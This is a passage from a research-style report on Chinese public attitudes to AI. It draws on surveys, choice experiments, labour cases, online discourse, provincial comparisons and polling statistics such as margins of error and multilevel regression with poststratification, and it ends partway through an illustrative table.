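People may object more to how a particular AI system works than to what it is used for. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with a choice experiment on 829 people in four countries, including 205 in China. They asked each person to imagine AI that helps with medical care, assesses a bank loan or delivers education, and then to choose 11 times between two systems, each described by four of 11 ethical features, such as privacy or fairness.

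Fairness and transparency mattered most to the Chinese respondents, but no feature mattered very much. An estimated 53% of them would choose a system that offered fairness over an otherwise identical one that offered social solidarity, the least valued feature overall. An estimated 51% would choose a system that avoided harm over one that offered social solidarity, compared with about 60% in Australia.

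The intended use also changed people's priorities. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine than in the other two settings, and fairness was the top priority for bank loans. In education, fairness, transparency and avoiding harm all mattered less. These differences are consistent with people wanting safeguards matched to the use, but the analysis combines all four countries and doesn't show whether they hold among Chinese respondents.

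Carroll and colleagues also sorted respondents with latent class analysis. The largest class, 47% of the whole sample, had hardly any preferences beyond wanting someone to be responsible for the system, and Chinese respondents were especially likely to belong to it. The researchers call this class "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. Some may instead have answered without much thought to collect the payment.

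A Chinese survey from 2023 produced a similar order. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng collected 1,052 online responses for *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public* (2025), partly by asking respondents to recruit others. Transparency ranked first, followed by fair algorithms, job protection and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. Information security had no statistically significant effect.

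Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine values by how closely each rating went with a person's general sensitivity to the ethics of AI, not by how important people said each value was. The average importance ratings were nearly tied, between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5. If nearly everyone cared about information security, including people who cared about little else, it would come near the bottom of such a ranking. The researchers suggest that government action on data protection has reassured the public, but their figures don't show this. And in 2024, Beijing students most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first among the risks.

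Transparency and fairness nevertheless ranked at or near the top in both studies, which used quite different methods. People with these priorities might accept a high-risk use that is transparent and fair but reject a low-risk use that is neither, such as a shopping app that secretly charges loyal customers more.

### Whether people want different rules for different uses

If people judge uses of AI by risk, they should want more caution in some areas than in others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a choice experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,036 respondents in China. People chose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, and varied in who would write the rules and whether the rules would be national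 or international.

Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals over innovation proposals by 12 percentage points. The preference was nearly the same for all three areas, but the experiment included no harmless use, so people's views may still depend on the use. Someone who wants safety first in offices, police stations and armies may still want translation apps to develop as fast as possible. They may also want different restrictions in each area, such as a ban on some weapons but only a complaints office for hiring software.

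China was the only country where the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the result is compatible with a weak preference for safety or with none. Chinese respondents preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology companies, and national rules to international ones.

China's support for regulating AI was among the highest, so lack of interest in regulation can't be the reason. Many respondents may expect regulation to promote both innovation and safety, as official policy promises. In the 2023 survey, too, the 90.81% who wanted mandatory safeguards endorsed them for every large model used in social services, with no distinction between risky and harmless uses.

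### The case for ranking uses by risk

The best argument for the low-risk position is that the cost of an error varies far more between uses than the error rate does. Suppose a translation app makes a mistake in one of every 100 uses, at an average cost of 1 yuan, and a diagnostic system makes one in every 1,000, at an average cost of 100,000 yuan. The diagnostic system makes mistakes a tenth as often, but its expected harm is 100 yuan per use, compared with 0.01 yuan for the app. A single limit on the pace of all AI development would either delay the app unnecessarily or allow the diagnostic system into use too early.

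Starting with low-risk uses also gives developers time to find and correct faults. Engineers can learn how a model fails at sorting parcels, and fix it, before a similar model controls a lorry. Sorting mistakes are also easier to undo than mistakes in a hospital, which may not be discovered for years.

The position is also a plausible compromise, because it gives factory owners who want speed most of the machines they are asking for and gives worried parents limits on the systems that frighten them most. It resembles the State Council's "AI Plus" programme, which combines speed with caution.

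### Where the ranking becomes difficult

Delaying AI can also harm people. If doctors working alone make the same 100,000-yuan mistake twice in every 1,000 cases, the diagnostic system halves the expected harm, and going without it costs each patient 100 yuan on average. People often already make many errors in the uses where errors do the most harm, so a rule that delays all of these uses could lead to deaths. Supporters of the low-risk position can reply that nobody knows the system's real error rate until it is tested in hospitals. That is a good reason to run trials, but a weaker reason to keep the system out once the trials have gone well.

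The public and experts may also rank the risks differently. The Chinese respondents in the 71-scenario comparison saw little risk in AI that decides on loans, whereas the European Union's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The respondents saw even less risk in AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. But Carroll and colleagues cite cases of chatbots that promoted eating disorders and suicide, so an AI companion for lonely people is not obviously safe.

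It isn't clear whether the government should follow the experts' ranking or the public's. Experts usually know more about how often AI systems fail, but ordinary people have to live with the result and know more about the alternative to AI, such as a loan officer who favours his friends. They may also object to a use for reasons that an expert's estimate of accidents leaves out, as the opposition to phone monitoring suggests.

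Accepting some uses of AI while restricting others is hardest with general-purpose models, because the same model can write a birthday poem, advise on a medicine and help plan an air strike. Regulators can restrict a use that depends on a hospital, carmaker or bank, since they can inspect the institution and withdraw its licence. They have much less control over someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain. That person is using a low-risk writing aid as a high-risk diagnostic system, and nobody but the company that runs it is likely to know.

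People's opinions about one use of AI may also affect their opinions about others. In the nine-country survey, those who expected AI to benefit society were much more willing to accept its use in war. Jungherr and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they can't say whether one view causes the other. But if expecting benefits does make people more accepting, years of good experience with translation and parcel sorting could make the public more willing to accept AI weapons, even if the weapons were no safer.

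## Online discussion, labour disputes and interviews

People in China also express views on AI outside polls, by looking up a phrase, sharing a joke, suing an employer or talking to a reporter. This evidence can reveal worries that no questionnaire covers, but not how common they are, because people who post, sue or give interviews are self-selected. Most of it also concerns AI already in use in offices or on the roads, and hardly any concerns how fast laboratories should build more capable systems.

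### "AI anxiety" and the OpenClaw craze

In early 2026, people in China rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can organise email and book travel. Semafor describes programmers earning easy money by going door to door to set it up. StratNews Global's *China* reports that in the same weeks, searches for "AI anxiety" (AI焦虑) on WeChat, China's most popular social media app, climbed from mid-February to a peak of more than 2 million on 10 March, far above the usual level.

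Someone who looks up the phrase may be anxious, or may just have heard it on a podcast. The phrase was appearing in so many articles and videos by then that the coverage probably prompted some of the searches.

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, thinks the rush to install OpenClaw was "closer to grassroots career panic" than to enthusiasm, because Chinese media kept telling people that learning the latest AI tool would get them a well-paid job. In ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy described a similar fear that if people don't learn OpenClaw, an employer will hire someone who has. This worry about falling behind other workers might make people want AI to slow down, but it might just as easily make them sign up for an AI course.

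The craze didn't last. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that within a month many people found that running their own agent took too much time, skill and money. By September, according to Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet was calling the software a "relic of the past". The decline fits Zhao's explanation, but genuine enthusiasts might also have given up because of the expense.

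Office workers have also been joking about their replacement. Tianyi Zhou, a software developer, created colleague.skill, a program billed as a way to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful after AI has taken their jobs. ChinaTalk quotes the line "My 'Skill' is uploaded; my cubicle has been emptied." The jokes are at least as much about employers as about software, and programmers who enjoy them may be building AI agents themselves.

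Officials have noticed public anxiety about AI. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* quotes an article in *Science and Technology Daily* headed "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The article told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will be left behind. If people discuss AI anxiety less on Chinese platforms in future, it will therefore be hard to tell whether they are less anxious or the platforms have followed this advice.

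### How many people fear for their skills

Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest AI developers, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025. Nearly 80% feared that AI would reduce the value of their professional skills, and younger people reported more anxiety about their occupations. ChinaTalk, which reports the result in English, does not give the question's wording or say how Tencent recruited respondents. It also describes the 80% as a share of "interviewees", who may be a smaller group than the 3,000. The figure is too poorly documented to use as an estimate for the country, or even for Chinese internet users.

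Other surveys found much less worry. Huanqiu's *Z世代AI使用报告* describes a 2025 survey of young people by the social app Soul, in which 13.5% said AI often made them anxious and 23.2% said it occasionally did. The remaining 63% were not very anxious or not anxious at all. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese* (Wei, 2026) cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about AI taking jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025. More respondents (45.79%) were concerned that people who rely too much on AI would lose their own abilities.

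These results may be compatible, because workers can keep their jobs even when their skills lose value. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, who said that pay in his industry had fallen by more than half over the years. But he had more work than before, at least for now, because he was helping to train an AI model to translate. He could truthfully have answered yes to Tencent's question and no to one about displacement.

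In the Soul survey, 33% of the people who felt anxious worried that AI was developing too fast for them to keep up, and 28.6% worried that it would take their job. Those worried about speed were about 12% of everyone surveyed. Some of them may have wanted more training instead of a slowdown, and other respondents may have wanted a slowdown for different reasons, so the figure isn't an estimate of support for one.

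### Posts about AI ethics before ChatGPT

In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) classified by hand 395 WeChat articles and 372 answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students. They collected these by searching posts up to the end of 2020 for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", then removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports.

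| Overall view of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both risks and opportunities | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly opportunities | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

Among posts that took a view, 38% on WeChat and 41% on Zhihu stressed risks. Zhihu users look more worried overall mostly because fewer of them withheld judgement. The platforms differed more in their concerns. Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, and they were most concerned with privacy, bias and who is responsible when AI fails. Ordinary users wrote roughly two-thirds of the Zhihu answers and paid more attention to jobs and the future of humanity.

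The search terms favoured critics, since people who write about the ethics of a technology usually have a problem in mind. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Mao and Shi-Kupfer, found that social media posts about AI in general mostly repeated the state media's emphasis on economic benefits. Mao and Shi-Kupfer compared their judgements on only 20 items from each platform and then coded one platform each, so some of the differences between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two of them coded.

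The most common advice on Zhihu was that people should improve themselves and learn to live with AI. It made up 28.3% of recommendations there, compared with 4.8% on WeChat, where authors preferred laws and standards. Only 14.2% of the Zhihu answers recommended anything, so the 28.3% represents about 15 posts. That is very little evidence that people across China tend to adapt to technology without complaint.

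All of these posts date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. They are mainly useful for showing that Chinese people were publicly discussing the dangers of AI well before the anxiety of 2026. Online criticism sometimes had consequences. In 2018 the AI company Megvii posted a demonstration of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions at school. After many people criticised it online, the Ministry of Education said it would regulate AI in schools.

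### Robotaxis in Wuhan

In late June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter about its drivers' falling income, accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of people at the bottom of society. Sheehan points out that the letter dealt more with ride-hailing apps than with the robotaxis that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, was introducing in the city. But the passages on robotaxis spread fastest. About two weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument over robotaxis became one of the top subjects on Chinese social media.

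It is unclear whether the drivers did anything more than complain. Semafor reports that they paralysed the service by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling them. Sheehan heard the same story from a contact but found no trace of it online. He thinks it may have been a rumour, or that censors may have removed the evidence, though he finds such thorough removal unusual. A *New York Times* article, which The Star ran as *Where are China’s AI doomers?*, reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. The amount of criticism still online is therefore a poor measure of how much people wrote.

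The complaint in the letter was about income, and safer robotaxis would not have resolved it, since a robotaxi that never crashed would be an even stronger competitor. A driver who wants robotaxis kept off the streets for this reason is asking for restraint in one use of AI, as supporters of the low-risk position do, but he fears harm from the technology working well. He may not object to AI in factories or hospitals.

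The dispute seems to have influenced policy far more than its size would suggest. Several people in China's AI policy circles independently told Sheehan that it had made officials take job losses seriously. He also asked about a dozen such people to rank seven risks of AI in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Jobs rose from sixth to second. Sheehan calls these exercises "very unscientific", and they did not cover the general public.

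### Dismissals in Beijing and Hangzhou

Officials have publicised two cases won by workers who lost their jobs to AI. The first worker, Liu, collected data by hand in Beijing until his employer automated the work. A labour arbitration panel awarded him compensation in a case publicised in December 2025. The second, Zhou, checked an AI model's output for a technology company in Hangzhou. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company decided AI had reduced the need for his work, offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. He won in arbitration and then in two courts, and according to ChinaTalk the company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, which is more than ten months of his old salary.

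Both cases depended on a rule in Chinese labour law that allows an employer to end a contract after a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which it was based. The state news agency Xinhua argued in a commentary, quoted by Sheehan, that adopting AI does not qualify, because such a change must be unforeseeable and beyond the control of both sides, whereas a company chooses to adopt AI and can foresee the result. In Xinhua's view, a company that then fires the worker makes him bear the consequences of its own business decision.

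The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also found, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that the company had not shown any of the usual grounds for dismissal, such as downsizing or operational difficulties. The decisions don't stop companies from using AI, and a firm in real financial trouble might still have a lawful reason to cut staff, but the availability of cheaper software is not a sufficient reason by itself.

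Chinese courts are not bound by each other's decisions the way American courts are. According to ChinaTalk, a case's national importance often depends on whether senior officials want to use it to send a signal. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court published this case on 28 April 2026, three days before International Workers' Day, in a collection of model cases about protecting both AI companies and workers. The publicity is good evidence of what officials want employers to hear, but only indirect evidence of what the public thinks.

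It is even weaker evidence of a wish to slow AI development. Zhou wanted compensation for an unlawful dismissal, and the job he had lost existed only because his employer was developing AI. Someone in his situation could support fast development and still expect severance pay. The same is true of the well-known voice actors who protested in March 2026 because companies had used their voices to train AI without permission. Some of them might be satisfied if companies asked permission and paid them.

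The decisions may still slow the use of AI at work by making it more expensive to replace people. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see them as a way to gain time. On 23 October 2026 the State Council went further and told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast AI spreads in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, thinks it is new for so senior a body to call so clearly for slower adoption, though he describes the policy as still strongly in favour of spreading AI. A factory worker who tells a pollster that AI should come to assembly lines more slowly is now close to the official position, so self-censorship should be less of a problem for that question than for one about slowing AI development as a whole.

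### What workers tell reporters

Most of the people reporters have interviewed worry about AI but use it anyway. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. He told Chan and Fu that even if AI turns out to be a disaster, "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". Wang Zhicheng, a scriptwriter, resigned after his employer's parent company laid off about half of its 13 writers. He now makes picture books and regards AI as a tool like Microsoft Word. Most of the workers in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) felt some anxiety, believed that nobody could stop the spread of AI, and thought they had to adapt.

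Whom reporters choose to interview affects this picture. Someone who has started again as an author makes a better story than someone who has given up, and a person who is angry with the government may not want to give a foreign news agency their name. Wang Hanyang, a technology writer who has travelled widely in rural China, complained to ChinaTalk that the Chinese founders and investors who explain their country to Silicon Valley lead lives that have "nothing to do with average Chinese people".

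### Four explanations for Chinese enthusiasm

Observers disagree about why Chinese respondents are so positive about AI in international polls. The simplest explanation is that AI has been useful to them. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, says AI can already help people with many things, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. Chinese companies have built assistants into the apps people use to find restaurants and buy shoes, and most of the leading models are free. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, writes about a four-year-old son who asks the chatbot Doubao about black holes. Wei stops videos that look unreliable but wants the boy to learn to use AI, just as he will have to learn to use a smartphone.

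Others point to national pride. When the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, an AI video generator, in early 2026, a hashtag about the praise it was getting abroad became one of the most popular on Chinese social media. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* traces this pride to the Opium Wars of the 19th century, when foreign powers plundered a China that had been slow to industrialise. People who have learned that lesson at school think a country must master new technology or suffer at the hands of those who do, so they see slowing down as itself dangerous.

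A third group trusts the state to prevent harm. Some parents told the *New York Times* that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit a model that produced anything harmful. On this view, strict control makes rapid adoption safe. But these parents may have seen few reports of failures, because the government also censors bad news about some of the products it approves.

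Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in the magazine Asterisk that much of the enthusiasm for AI is hard to distinguish from fear. In the 1990s the government restructured state industry and tens of millions of workers lost their jobs. Officials treated the change as inevitable and discussed only how to make it less painful. Because other people were getting rich at the same time, many concluded that those left behind had been lazy or unskilled. Qian uses the anthropologist Xiang Biao's term for the resulting attitude, a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity for fear that there won't be another. Learning English and coding were two such opportunities. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 people installed OpenClaw despite official warnings about its security.

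If Qian is right, respondents may say that the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks because they think it is too important to miss, whether or not they look forward to it. Qian compares this with mobile payment, which people adopted because it was convenient and because shopping became impractical without it. She accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, and that the same person can be enthusiastic about AI and also feel that it is too important to miss.

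Fei's remark about having to use AI because everyone else does fits Qian's argument very well. But Sheehan notes that most Chinese people became much richer during 45 years of disruption, so they may have been confident that AI would work out well too, rather than resigned to it. It is also unclear how far Qian's explanation is specific to China. A translator in Germany with no memory of mass layoffs may retrain because he can't stop his industry from changing. Many of the young people who now worry about AI were born after the layoffs. Qian replies that the attitude has spread to other regions and classes, which is plausible but makes her argument harder to test.

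### How to tell the explanations apart

The four explanations can apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. They suggest different views on how fast AI should develop.

| Reason for enthusiasm | Evidence that would support it | Likely view on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday benefits | Approval rises where a useful service arrives first | Wants good products soon, may not care about more powerful models |
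| National pride | People prefer the same product when they hear that it is Chinese | Wants China to move at least as fast as its rivals |
| Trust in the state | Approval falls after a failure that regulators should have prevented | Accepts speed under supervision |
| No permitted alternative | People who welcome AI would also welcome a delay that applied to everyone | Might prefer a slower pace if one were possible |

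The last row would be the easiest to test in a survey. Someone who hurries to learn AI only because her colleagues are doing so should be relieved if everyone had to slow down, while someone who enjoys the technology should be disappointed. Researchers could ask one random group whether they would like AI to enter workplaces more slowly, and ask a second group the same question after telling them that the delay would apply equally to every worker and company in China. Much higher support in the second group would favour Qian's explanation. A third group could also be told that other countries would slow down too. If support rose only in that group, fear of China falling behind would be the more likely reason.

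## How opinion differs between provinces

No one appears to have published provincial figures on how many people want AI to develop quickly, to start with low-risk uses, or to slow down. The national surveys also don't report provincial results on broader questions about AI, although local polling organisations, such as those in Guangzhou, may hold some that few outsiders have seen. The evidence on regional differences comes mostly from online comments, search records, interviews and surveys of particular groups. It suggests that people in Beijing and along the east coast may discuss AI more than people in western China, and perhaps like it more, but none of it covers how fast they want AI to develop.

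### Surveys with respondents in several places

The 2024 science literacy survey could fill much of this gap, because the 15,149 people who answered its AI questions live across all 31 provinces. But Tang and colleagues compare them by education, occupation, age and urban or rural residence, not by province.

The Academy of Social Sciences' surveys of internet users have the same limitation. The 2023 round averaged 250 respondents per city across 20 cities, but Yang and Zhang break down the results only by age and education, so readers can't tell whether levels of worry differed between cities.

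Several studies cover a single city. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Shanghai residents by Zhou Baohua and Zhao Luming as evidence that younger and better-educated people know more about AI and accept it more readily. That study compares people within Shanghai, so it doesn't show whether the city as a whole is keener on AI than Henan. Yang's *Report highlights AI awareness* describes a Shanghai Open University report, probably from 2019, based on responses from 6,500 residents. It found wide acceptance of AI among online learners, but people who study in their free time to keep up at work are hardly typical of the city.

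Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, and 35% supported a pause in AI development. Both universities are in Beijing but recruit from the whole country, so this figure isn't representative of Beijing.

The most direct comparison between provinces is a study of nurses. *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* reports that general attitudes to AI were most positive in Beijing, then Sichuan, then Yunnan. Knowledge of AI and confidence in using it followed the same order. The researchers suggest that Beijing's richer hospitals give nurses more training and more contact with diagnostic systems and robots. This is plausible, but a nurse in Yunnan who has never worked with such a system may score lower because she has no firm opinion rather than because she wants hospitals to delay adopting AI. Nurses are also better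 educated than most people, so the order could be different among farmers or drivers.

Small samples can make regional comparisons impossible. *Integrating AI Literacy with the TPB-TAM Framework to Explore Chinese University Students' Adoption of Generative AI* compares students in different parts of China, but it had too few respondents in the south to test its results there for statistical significance. It suggests that southern students may be more responsive to trust and convenience, but on that evidence this is a guess.

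Search records cover far more people. In *人工智能驱动的中国经济数字化转型* (2018), researchers at Tsinghua University and the internet company Baidu ranked cities by the number of Baidu searches for AI terms between January 2014 and June 2017. Beijing and Shanghai came first and second. Six of the top ten cities for basic AI terms were in the south, but the inland cities of Chengdu, Wuhan, Xi'an and Zhengzhou also made the list. The ranking used total searches rather than searches per person, which favored big cities. Searches also show only that people are paying attention to AI, and don't show whether they approve of it.

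### A map of online comments

*The Media Spatial Diffusion Effect and Distribution Characteristics of AI in Education* (2025) comes closest to a provincial map of attitudes to AI. Researchers at Macao Polytechnic University used a program to collect about 40,325 comments on AI in education from platforms including TikTok, the video site Bilibili and the microblogging site Weibo, finishing on 30 September 2024. After removing duplicates, advertisements, irrelevant remarks and very short texts, they had 37,135 comments, an average of about 1,200 per province.

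They then used SnowNLP, a free program for processing Chinese text, to class each comment as positive, neutral or negative. They say the program looks up the comment's words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms, allows for words such as "not", and calculates a score. A method like this can easily misread sarcasm. If a mother complained, "Wonderful, now my son's homework does itself", it would probably class her comment as positive.

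Positive comments outnumbered negative ones by roughly three to one in all 31 provinces, but scores still varied widely between regions. Positive scores were high in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang, fairly high in Shanxi, Sichuan, Chongqing and Hubei, and low in Tibet, Gansu and Qinghai. Negative scores were high in Heilongjiang, Jilin and Xinjiang, and also in Guangdong and Shanghai, where positive scores were high too.

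If the ratio of positive to negative comments is about the same everywhere, the maps probably show mainly how much people comment. Suppose people in Guangdong post 2,250 positive and 750 negative comments, and people in Tibet post 30 and 10. Guangdong would score far higher on both maps, although three-quarters of the comments that take a side are positive in each place. The researchers rescaled their data so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, partly to remove differences in population. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the provinces, so a province with more people would still tend to score higher.

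The researchers seem undecided about why scores are low in the western provinces. They describe people there as more cautious and less accepting, but at another point they attribute the low scores to a lack of discussion, not to rejection of the technology. The second explanation fits the three-to-one ratio much better.

Classification errors could also hide real differences between provinces. Suppose 90% of comments are positive in one province and 70% in another, and the program mislabels one in five positive comments and one in five of the others. The shares would appear as 74% and 62%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. The paper doesn't describe checking the program's labels against human judgement. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Status quo and predictors of Weibo users’ attitudes toward lesbians and gay men*, were more careful. Two of them independently coded 1,000 posts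 and compared the results, then one coded almost 40,000 by hand to train their program. Even so, its accuracy ranged from 65% to 85%, depending on the category.

### Whether neighbouring provinces are alike

To find out whether similar provinces lie next to each other, the Macao researchers calculated Moran's I. It compares each province's score with those of the places near it:

I = (N / Σwᵢⱼ) × Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

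Here N is the number of provinces, xᵢ is the score of province i, x̄ is the average score, and wᵢⱼ is the weight given to a pair of provinces. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. If two neighbours are both above average or both below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and raises I. If one is above and the other below, the product is negative and lowers I. A value near 1 means neighbours are very alike. With 31 provinces, a random arrangement would give about −0.03 on average.

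The result was 0.15 for positive comments and 0.17 for negative ones. Both were statistically significant, but they indicate only weak clustering. The researchers conclude from the slightly higher figure that negative feelings spread more easily from region to region. A difference of 0.02 is weak evidence for this, and comments collected only once can't show whether feelings spread. Neighbouring provinces may have similar opinions simply because they have similar incomes and numbers of people online.

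### Which provincial traits went with more comments

The researchers also tested 13 provincial traits. They grouped the provinces by one trait at a time and calculated q, the share of the variation in scores that lies between the groups. Income per person and urbanisation had the highest q, at about 0.5, followed by population density at 0.43. The frequency of digital-economy terms in local government reports had a q of only 0.03, so official enthusiasm in these reports had almost no connection with the comments.

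The q values for positive and negative comments were nearly identical (0.52 and 0.51 for income, for example). This would be expected if people in rich, urban provinces write more comments of both kinds. If income made people like AI, it should relate differently to positive and negative comments, although q doesn't show whether a trait raises or lowers the scores.

A regression shows whether each link is positive or negative, but the paper labels the traits differently in its results and discussion. The trait with the strongest positive link to both kinds of comment is the number of information service workers in one section and revenue from technology and software services in the other. The trait with a strong negative link to both is the number of patents granted in one section and income per person in the other. It is therefore unclear whether higher income went with fewer comments after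 accounting for the other traits.

The model accounts for 96.7% of the variation between provinces, but a high figure is easier to reach with 13 traits and only 31 provinces. In an ordinary regression, 13 sets of random numbers would account for about 43% on average. The model's fit is well above that, so the scores do track a real difference between provinces, most likely the number of people who work with technology and talk about it online.

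The same regional pattern appears in studies of other topics. *Public attitudes towards dialects* reports average scores for online opinion about regional forms of Chinese of 3.91 in the east, 3.50 in the centre and 2.00 in the west. Zheng and colleagues found that economic development and education predicted some aspects of more favourable attitudes to gay people. People in the east may be more positive about all these topics, or those who post online there may be younger and better educated. Either explanation could also account for the more positive comments about AI in the east.

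The map also covers only one use of AI, and only people who took the trouble to write a comment.

### Indifference in Guizhou

Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, is one of China's main locations for data centres. An international student at a leading Chinese university asked people there what they thought of the buildings, and described her findings to ChinaTalk in 2026. Most told her that the data centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us", and were neither hostile nor proud.

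Their reasons were practical. Temporary workers built the data centres, outsiders take the technical jobs, and young people still leave the province for better prospects. Many residents knew nobody in the industry. When she asked how the data centres had changed their lives, residents most often mentioned the Big Data Expo, held each August, when schools close and families spend a few days looking at technology exhibits. One taxi driver thought it was good for children to learn about technology.

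These conversations suggest that a province can be important to the AI industry without its residents caring much about AI. But ChinaTalk doesn't report how many people the student spoke to or how she chose them. She asked about data centres, and people who ignore a nearby one may still have strong views on AI in schools or factories. The interviews also don't show that Guizhou is unusual, since ChinaTalk found that complaints about data centres are rare across the Chinese internet.

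In a survey about the pace of AI development, people like these might choose "don't know", say that the present speed is fine, or agree with whatever the government plans. A pollster who left out "don't know" would record their indifference as support for one of the three positions.

### How uncertain provincial figures are

A survey with a large national sample can still have few respondents in each province. If the 15,149 people in the science literacy survey's AI sample were spread evenly over 31 provinces, each province would have about 489. Under simple random sampling, the margin of error in each province would be about 4.4 percentage points for an answer that half of respondents gave. A national poll of 1,000 people spread the same way would have about 32 per province and a margin of about 17 points.

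Comparing two provinces is harder, because chance affects both figures. With 489 people surveyed in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.3 percentage points. Rankings are even more misleading, because some provinces would score higher than others by chance even if exactly half the people in every province wanted faster development.

| Respondents nationally | Average per province | Margin for a 50% answer | Typical gap between top and bottom provinces if all were really the same |
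|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | ±17 points | 36 points |
| 4,050 | 131 | ±8.6 points | 18 points |
| 15,149 | 489 | ±4.4 points | 9 points |
| 100,000 | 3,226 | ±1.7 points | 4 points |

A newspaper using a poll of 1,000 people could therefore report that 68% in one province want faster AI and only 32% in another, even if opinion were the same in both. Comparing every province with every other also involves 465 pairs for the 31 provinces. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 23 pairs would appear to differ even if none did.

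Real samples are not spread evenly across provinces. If the science literacy sample matched the population, it would include only about 39 people from Tibet, with a margin of error of 16 points. Weighting and interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood usually widen the margins. If they doubled the variance, the average margin would rise from 4.4 points to 6.3.

A larger survey is feasible. The 2022 and 2023 rounds of the science literacy survey each included more than 90,000 people aged 18 to 35 alone, compared with about 12,000 in 2024. A question on the pace of AI development in a round of that size would give usable figures for most provinces.

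### Estimating provincial opinion with a model

Researchers can also get better provincial estimates from a smaller survey by using multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). They use the whole national sample to model how opinion varies with traits such as age, schooling and place, then combine the results with census figures to estimate opinion in each province. Nobody seems to have published such estimates for Chinese opinion on AI, but *Growing climate change risk concerns with rising regional disparities in China* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to opinion on climate change.

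The researchers used a nationally representative 2010 survey of 11,783 people and their own January 2023 online survey of 4,050. One question was whether climate change is China's most urgent environmental problem. They divided respondents into three age groups, eight levels of schooling, two sexes and two kinds of hukou, the household registration that classes people as rural or urban. This makes 96 types of person, or 2,976 combinations of type and province. The 2023 survey had fewer than 1.4 respondents per combination on average, far too few to calculate average opinion in each.

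The regression estimates all the combinations together. In simplified form, the chance that a person answers yes is

P(yes) = logit⁻¹(γ + α(age) + α(schooling) + α(sex) + α(hukou) + α(combination) + α(place))

The starting value γ is the same for everyone, and each α is an adjustment for one of the person's traits. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns their sum into a probability. In an invented example, a starting value of −1.2 corresponds to a 23% chance of saying yes. If having a degree adds 0.3, living in a certain province subtracts 0.2 and the other adjustments are zero, the sum is −1.1 and the chance rises to 25%.

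The model is "multilevel" because it treats the adjustments for different groups as related. It assumes that most provinces are close to what their characteristics would predict, so it pulls extreme results towards that prediction. The pull is strongest where there are few respondents. Xia and colleagues based the predictions on regional economic output, temperature and past extreme weather.

The pull toward the model's prediction is weaker in provinces with more respondents. Suppose that in an imaginary AI survey, 60% of a province's respondents want faster development, but the model predicts 50% from the province's characteristics, and provinces typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. The weight on the respondents' answers is then about n/(n + 100), where n is the number of respondents. With 32 respondents, the weight is 24% and the estimate is about 52%, while with 489 the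 weight is 83% and the estimate is about 58%.

The last step, poststratification, adjusts the estimates to match each province's mix of people. The researcher multiplies the model's estimate for each type of person in a province by that type's share of the province's population in the census. The following invented example shows this for support for slower AI development, using only four types of people.

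| Type of resident | Share of sample | Share of population | Estimated support for slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, graduate | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| Town, non-graduate | 35% | 38% | 30% |
| Rural, graduate | 10% | 3% | 25% |
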